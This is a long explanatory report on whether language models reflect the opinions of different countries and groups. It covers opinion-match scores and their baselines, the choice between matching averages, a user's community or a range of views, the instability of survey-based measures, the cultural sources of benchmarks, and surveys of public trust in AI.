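The models did worse on religion than on politics, but it's less clear that religion is an especially weak subject. In a breakdown by subject, both models' non-religious scores are identical to their scores on government and politics, their best subject. GPT-4o mini scored 0.888 on questions about things like age, education and income, lower than its score on religion. On two other measures of distance, Gemini was slightly closer to people on religious questions than on the rest.

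The researchers also tested how models treat members of particular faiths. They gave GPT-4o mini pairs of positive and negative scenarios about Indian religious groups and asked which was more plausible. They used its choices to calculate two chess-style ratings for each group, one for how often the model chose the group's negative scenarios and one for how often it chose the positive ones. The negative rating was 29 points higher than the positive rating for Shia Muslims, 23 points higher for Sunni Muslims and 17 points higher for Jains. For Hindus, the positive rating was 13 points higher.

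The model also favoured positive scenarios for Sikhs, Christians and Sufis, so this isn't simply a bias against minorities. A model could match Indian opinion on average and still rate negative scenarios about Shia and Sunni Muslims as more believable than positive ones, and a match score for the whole country would not reveal that.

### What counts as reasonable?

Some judgements don't look like opinions at all. American law often asks whether somebody's behaviour was "reasonable", for instance how long a shop may take to clean up a spill, without defining the word. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models to give a reasonable amount for 25 such things, and compared their answers with those of about 250 people. (They asked another 250 for the ideal amount instead.)

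The models' answers were usually within the range of the human ones, but they varied less and often differed in the same direction. These are some of the median answers:

| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
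| Ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues conclude that models may lean towards governments and companies. However, US law generally gives the government 90 days to carry out a deportation order, so the models may have been repeating a rule from their training data rather than favouring the government. The models also agreed almost unanimously that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home, which is a common legal requirement in US states.

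The models' answers were more similar to those of men than women, white people than people of other races, people aged 45 or over than younger people, and people with a degree than those without one. The differences were small. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of answers, the average similarity was 0.702 for white respondents and 0.686 for the others, and 0.702 for men and 0.695 for women.

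All four differences were statistically significant, but this is weak support because the researchers drew thousands of simulated sets of answers from the same few hundred people. Drawing more sets makes almost any difference significant without adding new information about people. Patel and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

The result for age is nearly the reverse of what OpinionQA found, where people over 65 were among the worst-matched groups. The two studies used different models, age bands and questions. A model can be close to older people on how long a traffic stop should last but far from them on religion or abortion, so a result from one set of questions does not show that models "think like" a particular group.

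### Should models match the average?

These gaps are faults only if the model should have matched the people in question. Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating OpinionQA as a target to maximise, because a model that matched the public perfectly would also share the public's prejudices. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the question of whose values models should follow as important and unaddressed.

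Liu and colleagues propose average human opinion as the ideal. Countries disagree, so no model can match all of them, but an average at least doesn't make one country the standard. It also gives developers a number to aim for, which anyone with the survey data can check.

But there is no single average. Suppose that 80% of people in a country of 9 million agree with a statement, and 20% agree in a country of 1 million. If every person counts equally, 74% agree:

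(9 × 80% + 1 × 20%) ÷ 10 = 74%

If every country counts equally, only 50% do, and each person in the small country has nine times the influence of a person in the large one. Weighting countries by population avoids this imbalance but lets large countries outvote small ones.

The World Values Survey interviews at least 1,000 people in almost every country, whatever its size. If researchers pool all the answers without weighting them by population, each of Mongolia's 3.5 million people counts for far more than each of China's 1.4 billion. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese opinion was unlike that of most other countries they looked at closely, so weighting China by its population could move the average considerably.

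It is also unclear how a chatbot should reflect a split in public opinion. Suppose 74% of people think it is acceptable to move a parent into a care home. If the chatbot's answers match that split, it will tell about three in four users, at random, that this is acceptable and the rest that it isn't. If it always gives the majority's answer, its answers no longer match the split.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls the literal approach distributional pluralism and recommends it for jobs such as simulating a population or testing a survey before real people take it. Those are sensible uses, but few people who ask a chatbot for advice want the opinion of a randomly chosen person.

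The most serious problem is that the majority may hold harmful views. One question in GlobalOpinionQA is whether men make better business executives than women. If 60% of people agreed, a model that matched them would say yes 60% of the time, including to women who asked. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model will repeat harmful views as often as people hold them, and suggest ruling out unreasonable answers first. But the model would then match only the opinions somebody had chosen to keep, rather than those of the whole population.

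### Should they match the user's community?

A model could instead adapt to the person asking. Someone planning a funeral in Jakarta probably wants to know what relatives there will expect, not what the average person worldwide would think appropriate. Sorensen and colleagues call this adaptation steerable pluralism and argue that a model with one fixed outlook is less useful to anyone who doesn't share it.

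Deciding which community a user belongs to is difficult. Language is a poor guide, since a Spanish speaker may live in Madrid, Mexico City or Los Angeles. Country is a little better, but people in the same country still disagree.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show that a model can match a country's average opinion while misrepresenting the groups within it. Suppose a country has two groups of equal size, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second support a policy. A model that reversed these figures would still get the national average of 50% right, but its estimate for each group would be off by 60 percentage points.

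Models can also express a stereotype of a community instead of its actual opinions. About 31% of Russians told Pew that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, almost the same share as in the United States. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how a Russian would respond, it gave that answer a probability of 74%. *Global AI Cultures*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, warns against both this error and the opposite one, treating AI as if it came from no particular culture.

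A model that accurately reflects a community's opinions may still give some of its members bad answers. If a gay teenager in a country where most people condemn homosexuality asked a chatbot whether something was wrong with him, a model that matched his community would answer yes. Kazemi and colleagues raise this kind of case, and suggest that governments, companies and civil society agree on a minimum standard of values, much as countries did with the Geneva Conventions. Such a standard would protect the teenager, but it would have to overrule most of the people around him, many of whom would call it a foreign imposition.

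This objection applies to models that speak for a community, not to models that describe one. A chatbot can accurately tell the teenager what most people in his country believe, and warn him of the legal risks, without endorsing their view.

### Should they present a range of views?

A model can also set out the main reasonable positions and let the user choose. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. This approach suits questions with several reasonable answers, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre. If a question has a correct answer, such as whether smoking causes cancer, the model should simply give it.

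This approach has several advantages. Nobody has to choose one population for the model to imitate, and people in a minority can find their own view in the answer. Users also see arguments they might not have thought of, which may help them reach a more considered judgement. The approach is also fairly close to what chatbots already do, since long answers often mention a few perspectives.

Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people and keeping the answers that enough of them support, which brings back the problem of weighting. Suppose the minimum is 10%, and a view has 2% support in the country of 9 million and 60% in the country of 1 million. The view has 7.8% support if people count equally, so the model leaves it out, but 31% if countries count equally, so the model includes it.

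A threshold also doesn't exclude popular views that deny other people's rights. If a third of people think that women shouldn't be allowed to work without their husband's permission, a model following a purely numerical rule would present this as one reasonable position among several. The definition by Sorensen and colleagues allows developers to add restrictions, for safety or other reasons, but developers can't determine from a survey what those restrictions should be.

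A list of views can also mislead readers about how much support each one has. If a chatbot gives one paragraph to a view that 95% of experts hold and another to a view that 5% hold, readers may think the experts are evenly split. Stating the level of support would help, although Sorensen and colleagues note that models were bad at this in 2024. Some tasks don't allow a list at all, because a model that screens job applications or decides which comments to delete has to apply one standard.

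Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on these questions and found only four that tested whether models cover the range of views people hold. All four looked at a general population, and none looked at particular countries or groups within them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a single small model to present several views directly.

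### Should they decline to take sides?

A chatbot could also refuse to give an opinion on contested questions, an option outside the three kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues describe. This is appealing because even a slight lean in a system that talks to hundreds of millions of people could influence a great many of them in the same direction, and nobody elected the company that trained it.

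Staying neutral is difficult because an answer meant to avoid taking a position can itself be one. On the question about unmarried sex, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested chose "depends on the situation", then added that as an AI it doesn't make moral judgements. It presumably gave this answer to stay neutral, but people who consider such sex always wrong, or never wrong, would reject it.

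Santurkar and colleagues go further and argue that any response, including a refusal, conveys an opinion. That is too strong as a general claim, since a doctor who won't tell patients how to vote isn't taking sides, but it is right about some questions. If a user asks whether it is wrong to beat a child for being left-handed and the chatbot replies that views differ, it has treated the question as open when it should have answered it.

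Many opinions also come up in tasks where the model isn't asked for an opinion and so can't decline to give one. A draft employment contract, for example, either bans the employee from working for competitors for some number of months or doesn't. Either choice favours one side, and the user who asked for the draft may never notice that the model made a choice.

These targets suit different tasks. Matching a population makes sense for simulating a survey, and describing a community's expectations makes sense for planning a funeral. When someone asks a general chatbot a contested moral or political question, presenting the main views seems the best default, because it requires neither information about the user nor an exact figure for world opinion. This approach still needs a minimum standard of rights that doesn't depend on majority opinion, and developers should state that standard openly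 rather than present it as a finding about public opinion.

### What do people say they want?

In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, Google researchers van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,629 adults in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025 about how AI should depict people's cultures. They did not ask which opinions AI should express, so the answers bear only indirectly on the choice between these targets.

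Respondents thought it more harmful for AI to give an inaccurate result than to give none, whether or not they knew much about the technology. This supports a model declining to answer when it doesn't know enough about a culture to describe it properly. It doesn't show whether people want a chatbot to stay silent on abortion, where the problem is disagreement rather than ignorance.

The survey also gives a reason to doubt that matching a user's country would be enough. When people picked the three parts of their identity that mattered most to their culture, 48% chose religion or tradition and 36% chose nationality. In Nigeria, 70% chose ethnicity or tribe and 27% chose nationality.

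These overall figures also depend on weighting. The researchers write that they adjusted the combined results to reflect each country's population, but 48% is the unweighted share of all respondents who chose religion or tradition (2,729 of 5,629). Weighting the national results by population would raise it to about 54%, mostly because India would then make up nearly half the total.

The samples also have gaps. The researchers call them nationally representative, but they recruited online and didn't always meet their quotas for age and sex. Their breakdown shows that every Nigerian respondent was under 35 and more than half of the Americans were under 25. The Indian survey was only in English.

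The share of respondents who said some aspects of people's culture should never appear in generative AI ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, where only 56 people took part and the margin of error was about 13 points. Respondents' examples included prayers in Nigeria, slavery in the United States and massacres in Indonesia. One German respondent didn't want AI to depict people at all, because of the risk of fake images.

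van Liemt and colleagues see a "significant global consensus" that some things should be off limits. Their figures show disagreement instead. There was no country where a majority said yes, and in eight of the 13 more people said no than yes, with the rest unsure.

The researchers suggest that models could refuse more often to discuss topics that are sensitive in the user's region. In Nigeria, 34% of respondents said that some parts of their culture should be off limits, and 45% said that none should. A chatbot that refused to discuss prayers with Nigerian users would respect the wishes of some of the 34%, but it would also turn away a Nigerian student who wanted help understanding a prayer.

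## How can representation be measured, and what do the measures miss?

Most measures of representation are averages, and a model can do well on an average while missing nearly all the differences between groups. Newer measures check those differences separately, and recent models do badly on them. Survey answers also change with the wording of the question and how researchers collect them. A broad pattern, such as a lean towards Western values, is therefore more trustworthy than any model's exact score.

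### Why a score needs a baseline

A model can get a high opinion match score even if its answers aren't based on any information about the people it is compared with. In the previous section's example, putting 25% on every option scored 0.83. A model that spreads its answers this way scores highest where people are evenly divided, so some countries are easier to match than others.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by how well their answers matched those of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text, apparently because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options and the model's are fairly even too. An earlier study of DeepSeek-R1 by Liu and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek-R1 had picked up Mongolian views from regional media. An even spread is a simpler explanation,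 but nobody has tested it on that model.

Models can also score well by giving middling answers. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were similar, and near the middle of almost every scale. Such models will score well on a country whose people hold moderate views, because they give moderate answers whatever the country.

A score therefore needs a baseline. An even split is the easiest one to beat. A harder baseline gives every group the average answers of the whole population, so a model can beat it only by reflecting some of the differences between groups.

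### Erased, exaggerated and misassigned differences

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, propose a way to test for that knowledge. They divide survey respondents into groups by traits such as age and education, prompt a model to answer as members of each group, and calculate three scores from 0 to 1:

- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between each group's real answers and the model's answers for that group.
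- Adaptability compares the amount of difference between groups. The researchers measure the distance between every pair of groups and take the median, once for the people and once for the model. The score is the smaller median divided by the larger, so a model that halves or doubles the real differences gets 0.5.
- Structure tests whether the right groups differ. The researchers rank all the pairs from most to least alike, once for the people and once for the model, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A negative correlation counts as 0.

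The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

overall score = ∛(accuracy × adaptability × structure)

A zero on any part makes the overall score zero, so high accuracy cannot make up for a complete failure on structure, as it could with an ordinary average.

da Silva and colleagues illustrate this with three invented groups of equal size, whose average attitudes are 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Three invented models all reproduce the population's overall spread of answers perfectly, but one erases the differences between groups, one exaggerates them, and one gives group B's answers to group C and C's to B.

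| | Distances A–B, A–C, B–C | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real groups | 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 | | | | |
| Erases differences | 0, 0, 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerates differences | 0.17, 0.33, 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Swaps B and C | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three models would work equally well for estimating the national average, but only the exaggerating one would correctly show which groups disagree most.

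Multiplying the scores is harsh, though. The model that swaps B and C describes group A perfectly, yet gets the same overall score as the model that erases every difference, so the three separate scores are more informative than the total.

### "Machine bias"

The framework's main test uses data from *Machine Bias*, by Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025). They used four questions from the World Values Survey, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They sorted respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, survey round, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and gave models an interview-style prompt with each group's profile.

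The models' answers varied much less between groups than people's did. On happiness, the median distance between two groups was 0.115 for people and 0.033 for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. The models' predictions were worse than those of a simple statistical formula that used the same demographic traits, and only slightly better than randomly shuffled survey answers.

A model that hardly varies its answer will be right only about groups close to that answer. In some cases, a group's distance from the model's average answer explained more than 90% of the variation in the model's errors. Boelaert and colleagues also found that the direction of the bias changed from topic to topic with no clear pattern. They call this combination of low variation and unpredictable bias "machine bias". A model with a social bias would instead consistently favour the same people, such as the rich or the young.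 Machine bias may help explain why studies disagree about how well models match older people.

da Silva and colleagues reran the test with newer models, including Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method, the median accuracy was about 0.83 and the median structure about 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 combinations.

A baseline that gave every group the same average answers had an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.92, depending on the question, and equalled or beat the models in 157 of the 164 combinations. It had an advantage because the researchers calculated the average from the survey itself, while the models had to estimate it. Structure is better evidence of how well the models capture differences between groups, since a model can get the average wrong and still predict which groups differ.

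Of the 52 combinations that didn't involve Mixtral or the fine-tuned models, 43 understated the differences between groups and nine overstated them. Only one of those nine had a structure correlation above 0.1, so the extra differences were mostly between the wrong groups.

The structure scores probably make the models look slightly worse than they are. The happiness question had 26,981 respondents in 687 groups, or about 39 per group, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for a share near 50%. Some of the differences between groups are therefore due to chance, and even a model that matched each group's true opinions couldn't predict them. The 164 combinations also overlap heavily, since 96 of them come from versions of six models fine-tuned on German or Mexican survey answers. All the prompts were in English, and the respondents came from only five countries.

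### How opinions fit together

Population Fidelity examines one question at a time, but people's opinions on different questions are related. If groups that value obedience in children also tend to value religion, a model could get the average answer to each question right and still miss the connection.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested for such connections using World Values Survey questions and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. For each pair of questions, they calculated how closely the groups' average answers rose and fell together. They then compared the pattern of correlations among people with the pattern in a model's answers.

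Phi-3, a small model, had a correlation of only 0.158 with the human pattern when the prompt named the group it should represent. OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 trained on Reddit posts by members of each group, scored 0.090, even though it matched human answers to individual questions better than the prompted model did. For comparison, two random halves of the human respondents had a correlation of 0.999 with each other.

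A model can therefore score better on the usual measure and worse on this one. But each connection between two questions is calculated from only ten group averages, and the groups overlap, since a German woman counts as both a German and a woman. The study also used one small model from 2024, so it doesn't show how well today's large models would do.

Predicting individuals' answers is harder still. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave three models the demographic profiles of 100 real respondents and asked how each person would answer 16 questions. GPT-4o mini chose the exact answer about 40% of the time on questions about gender and politics, which the researchers describe as slightly above random. For example, one man with a middle level of education had agreed that university matters more for a boy than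 for a girl, but the model given his profile strongly disagreed.

Some of these errors are unavoidable because people with the same profile often disagree. Aiming only for more correct guesses would also be a mistake, because a model can make more of them by always giving a group's majority answer, which leaves out the minority's views.

### Who benefits from demographic prompts

These tests depend on telling a model whom to represent, and that instruction can make the match worse. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had 23 open models rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were, then compared their ratings with those of 971 people whose gender, age, race and education were known. With no profile in the prompt, the models were generally closest to White and college-educated raters, and about equally close to men and women.

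The researchers then added demographic profiles to the prompt. For models that had only been pretrained, this improved the average match with every racial, gender and education group. For the finished models, the average effect was close to zero, but the match improved slightly for White people and men and worsened for women and for Black and Asian people. The largest losses were on offensiveness, where a Black profile lowered the match with Black raters by 0.074 and a profile of a Black woman lowered it by 0.087.

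The next table shows why this looks like stereotyping. It gives offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, for the finished models only.

| Group | Real difference from the average rater | Change in the models' rating with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women rated the texts almost exactly as the average person did, but the models treated women as more easily offended. Black raters found the texts more offensive than average, and the models overstated this difference by about half.

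A profile can also improve a match for the wrong reason. The models gave emails an average politeness rating of 0.38, compared with 0.58 from people, and adding almost any profile raised the models' rating. This brought the models closer to the raters, but only five of the 11 profiles moved the rating in the direction that group differed from the average. An evaluation that reported only the improved match would make the models seem to understand the groups, when the profiles had mostly corrected a general tendency to rate emails too low.

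Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's ratings of a text often came from one or two people. When Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of raters, the finished models' default order of groups stayed the same, but some of the gaps shrank.

### Do survey answers reveal anything stable?

A match score is weak evidence about a model if the model's answers change whenever researchers rephrase the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this with five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

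Khan and colleagues also had models judge pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as in how individualist they sounded. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating them significantly changed its preferences on three of the six cultural contrasts. Telling it to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed its preferences on three of the six.

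Mazeika and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between saving people in different countries, and concluded that it valued the lives of some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and also found unequal preferences. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the question format largely creates such preferences. That may go too far, because a model could have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable reply and still favour some people when it has to choose. Software that allocates scarce ambulances has to choose, whereas a chatbot answering questions about the value of life can stay neutral. A test should therefore use the format that resembles how the model will actually be used.

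They also found that a country's position on one or two cultural dimensions poorly predicted its position on all six, which is a reason to ask about many subjects. The pattern isn't specific to models, since it appeared in the human data as well as the models' answers.

The best reply to this criticism comes from Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, who measured the instability instead of only demonstrating it. They asked 12 models ten questions, on subjects such as God, abortion and trust, with 30 versions of the instructions and ten repeated runs of one version. For each model and question, they calculated:

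noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across versions) ÷ spread between models

A value above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. This was true in 49 of 117 usable cases, and GPT-4o's value was above 1 on six of the ten questions.

The researchers also placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by how their people answer such questions. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries, and another by only 0.11.

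Even so, all ten models that gave enough usable answers fell in the self-expression half of the map, along with the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. This is only a rough location, but the result held for models from the United States, Europe and China. The ratio can't detect a Western lean that all the models share, however stable it is, because its signal is the difference between models.

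*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) likewise found that rewording the prompt had a measurable effect, but a small one compared with the type of culture the models were simulating. The evidence supports the claim that many models lean towards Western values, but it isn't enough to rank two models whose scores differ by a few hundredths, unless their order stays the same across several wordings.

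### Three ways to collect an answer

How researchers collect answers matters as much as the wording. They can read the model's next-word probabilities, ask it to state percentages, or ask the same question many times and count the answers.

Next-word probabilities are usually concentrated on one or two options. Repeated sampling also tends to return only a few options and can miss minority answers altogether. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) notes that an option with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples taken at a common setting that favours likelier answers.

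*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, found that stated percentages matched people's answers better than next-word probabilities did for every instruction-tuned model it tested. Stated percentages also need fewer requests than repeated sampling. In a test on travel destinations, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) got 34 or 35 destinations from a single request for percentages, while repeatedly asking Llama 3.3 to name one destination produced hardly any variety.

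But a model may write percentages that don't match its own behaviour. It might write that 55% of Egyptians disagree with a statement, then answer "agree" nearly every time it plays an Egyptian. *Speak vs. Know* compared the two methods for three open models told which country to represent. On 37% of questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model was most likely to choose.

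The stated percentages had better match scores (0.84 to 0.88) than the next-word probabilities (0.77 to 0.80). The two methods were about equally good at identifying a country's most common answer, so the advantage of the stated percentages came from their more realistic spread across the answers.

This affects the country scores in the previous section, which Liu and colleagues calculated from stated percentages. GPT-5's average of 0.862 may therefore reflect how well it estimates public opinion more than which opinions it expresses to users.

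*Speak vs. Know* proposes blending the two sets of numbers. In tests on six models, this raised the share of questions on which the top answer matched the model's behaviour from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the distance from human answers grew from 28.8% to 33.8%. A blend may be useful for simulating a survey, but for judging a model, reporting its estimates and its answers separately seems clearer.

Next-word probabilities are also becoming harder to use. Da Silva and colleagues couldn't get usable probabilities from GPT-5.6 Terra when it reasoned before answering, so they had to rely on sampled answers.

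### From survey answers to conversations

People rarely ask chatbots to pick from four options, so survey scores matter mainly if they predict what a model says in ordinary use. None of these studies directly tested whether they do. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may miss problems that appear in open-ended answers.

Scores based on direct questions may not predict how a model behaves in other tasks. Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 described African Americans favourably when asked directly, but linked their dialect to negative traits. A chatbot could similarly say that mothers and fathers should share childcare equally, then write a family timetable in which the mother does all of it.

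Free-text measures avoid multiple choice but have other weaknesses. In the study by MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues, for example, the models' long answers were hard to compare with residents' short ones.

A better test would pair each survey question with several realistic requests. A question about duties to ageing parents could be paired with requests for a family budget, a letter to a sibling and advice about a job abroad. People who didn't know the model's survey answers could judge which view each reply favoured. If the survey answers didn't predict those judgements, a high match score would be of little use to anyone choosing a chatbot.

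### Whom do the tests represent?

Benchmarks also come from particular people. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) distinguish a test's source users, who supplied its content, from its target users, whose needs its scores are meant to reflect. For a test built from medical licensing exams, the source users are the exam's writers, while the target users might be doctors in rural clinics on another continent.

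The researchers searched 11 English text benchmarks, including MMLU, for spellings, dates, times and units that suggest a particular country. American conventions made up between 62.4% and 94.4% of the matches. The highest figure, for TruthfulQA, is weaker evidence than it seems because only 7.6% of its questions contained any match. The researchers also treated "7 pm" as American, in contrast to "19:00", although people in Britain and India write "7 pm" too. When spelling was excluded, American conventions still made up most of the matches in eight of the 11 benchmarks.

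These conventions can affect scores. DROP, a reading test, uses a program that checks whether each answer is identical to the official one. When the researchers replaced official answers with equally correct versions, such as a date in another format, the share marked correct fell from 100% to 33.3%. The confidence interval for this decline is very wide, from 36 to 92 points. A second DROP measure, which gives partial credit, fell only to 77.2%. On TruthfulQA, two of the three measures of correctness didn't change. The problem can't arise in multiple-choice tests, where the model only picks a letter.

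Nayeem and Rafiei then read the documentation for these benchmarks and for five collections of captioned images. All 16 recorded where their content came from and mentioned intended users or uses, but none specified those users or uses in a form that others could check, such as a data field or a rule for applying the scores. This is a strict standard, particularly for image collections that developers use mainly for training. Still, without that information, a buyer can't tell whether a high score applies to the people who will use the system.

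The World Values Survey has a similar limitation. Williams and colleagues note that it grew out of a European project and that its questions carry Western assumptions. A model could match every country's answers and still misrepresent people's views on matters the survey's designers never thought to ask about, such as what people owe their ancestors.

Each of the five claims that people make with the word "representative" needs its own measure:

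| Claim | Suitable measure | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| The data is proportional | Representation ratio for a stated population | Text and images that nobody can trace to a group |
| The data has coverage | Amount of material for each group and topic, with checks on who wrote it | How much material a model needs to learn from |
| The system performs equally well for every group | Error rates for each group, and for combinations of groups, on tasks they really use it for | Traits nobody recorded and tasks nobody tested |
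| The model's answers match a population's opinions | Opinion match score beside a baseline, plus adaptability and structure, over several wordings | What the model says in ordinary conversations |
| People feel represented | Survey of a probability sample of those people | Whether the system actually serves them well |

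## Do people trust AI and feel that it represents them?

Many Americans aren't sure whose views AI's designers consider, but those who have an opinion tend to think the designers pay more attention to the views of men and White people than to those of women and of Black and Hispanic people. People in emerging economies trust AI more than people in rich ones do, even though models tend to match their opinions less closely and work less well in their languages. One plausible reason is that AI gives them more than they had before, which tests of models don't measure. The surveys don't prove this, and each measures a different kind of trust.

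### Whose views do designers consider?

The most direct evidence on whether people feel represented comes from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October that year. The experts lived in the United States and had written or presented work for a recent AI conference.

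Survey respondents rated how well "the people who design" AI programs take the experiences and views of six groups into account. The table shows the share who answered "very well" or "somewhat well".

| Group | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 75% | 42% |
| White adults | 73% | 40% |
| Asian adults | 50% | 25% |
| Women | 44% | 27% |
| Black adults | 27% | 19% |
| Hispanic adults | 25% | 17% |

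The public's figures are lower than the experts' largely because about four in ten people said they were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, roughly 70% thought designers served men well and 45% thought they served women well, close to the experts' figures. The public therefore seems less certain than the experts, but not more critical.

Women were less likely than men to think that AI designers take women's views into account well. Among experts, 27% of women and 50% of men thought so, compared with 22% and 33% among the public. The overall figure for experts was 44%, which implies that only about a quarter of them were women. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 39%.

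Pew Research Center surveyed too few Black and Hispanic experts to report their answers separately. The experts' 27% figure for how well designers consider Black adults therefore mostly reflects the opinions of experts who are not Black. Among the public, answers differed only modestly by race.

The question is about designers, not training data. How carefully a company consults Black users does not determine how much African American English its model is trained on. Experts disagree about whether designers or data matter more. In interviews for the same study, a White expert blamed text scraped from wealthy Western countries and said it was a misconception that malicious programmers put racism into models. A Black expert, who had asked for a picture of a Black family and got only biracial people, put more of the blame on the people who create the information.

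Many respondents were probably judging the technology industry rather than a product they knew. Only a third of the public had used a chatbot at the time, and the same groups had already stood out as well represented in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

### Complaints from frequent users

Cohere, a company that builds language models, collected 81 responses from users in more than 22 countries about their experience with AI for *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026). Among respondents, 38% gave AI less than 5 out of 10 for understanding their culture, and 63% said it had violated their cultural norms at least once.

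Some of the failures were practical. One participant asked in Kajkavian, a variety of Croatian, whether the number 11 tram was running and could not find out. The same participant got correct answers in English about a Toronto transit line, even when using its nicknames. Another asked in English for the average cost of a wedding and got estimates that were unrelated to costs in Egypt.

About 67 participants had a primary language other than English, and 60 of them switched out of it when using AI, usually into English. They switched mainly because they expected better and more accurate answers. That expectation may be out of date for exam questions, since Claude's best score in Yoruba is now almost as high as its score in English. But the participants complained most about creative writing, translation and writing messages, which multiple-choice exams don't test.

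These percentages don't describe AI users in general. Cohere recruited volunteers through social media and research contacts. Half worked in technology or engineering, and 85% used AI at least daily. People with a complaint may have been more likely to take part. On the other hand, most participants were fluent in English, so the survey largely missed people who can't switch to English when AI works poorly in their own language.

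One of the company's headline results is that 67% of participants expressed "moderate to strong agreement" that AI would further marginalise their culture or reduce it to stereotypes. This result is also weaker than it sounds, because the company counted every answer of 3 or more on a scale from 1 to 5. That includes the midpoint, and people picking numbers at random would have reached 60%.

### Trusted to do what?

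People can trust a chatbot to get facts right without trusting it to be fair, or trust it with a recipe but not with their medical records. Large surveys have covered several of these kinds of trust, so their percentages don't all measure the same thing.

The market research company Ipsos runs an annual international survey called the AI Monitor. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that in 2025, 54% of respondents agreed that they trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias toward any group of people, and 45% said the same about people.

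Users can't easily tell whether AI discriminates, because they see only the answers they get themselves. For example, Claude 3 Opus gave worse answers to users described as less educated Iranians than to those described as highly educated Iranians, but a less educated user would have had no way of knowing this.

Across the 32 countries in the 2026 edition, an average of 47% of people trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Ipsos' *The British reserve* puts the British figure at 37%, and reports that 38% of Britons trusted AI not to discriminate. AI training data contains far more English than any other language, so AI that works well in people's own language evidently doesn't guarantee their trust.

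In three international survey rounds in 2025, people trusted chatbots more than the companies that make them, according to *A global snapshot of trust and AI* by the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that collects public views on AI. The surveys, called the Global Dialogues, have about 1,000 participants in each round.

However, the two questions set different standards. One asked whether people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, and the other whether they trusted AI companies to do what is right. Someone might think a company treats artists or its own workers badly and still believe its chatbot gives customers good advice. Asking whether people trusted AI companies to act in their users' best interests would have made the comparison fairer and might have produced a smaller gap.

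In the same surveys, distrust of faith and community leaders to act in people's best interests was 13 percentage points higher than distrust of chatbots to do so. Of the institutions and professions covered, people trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots.

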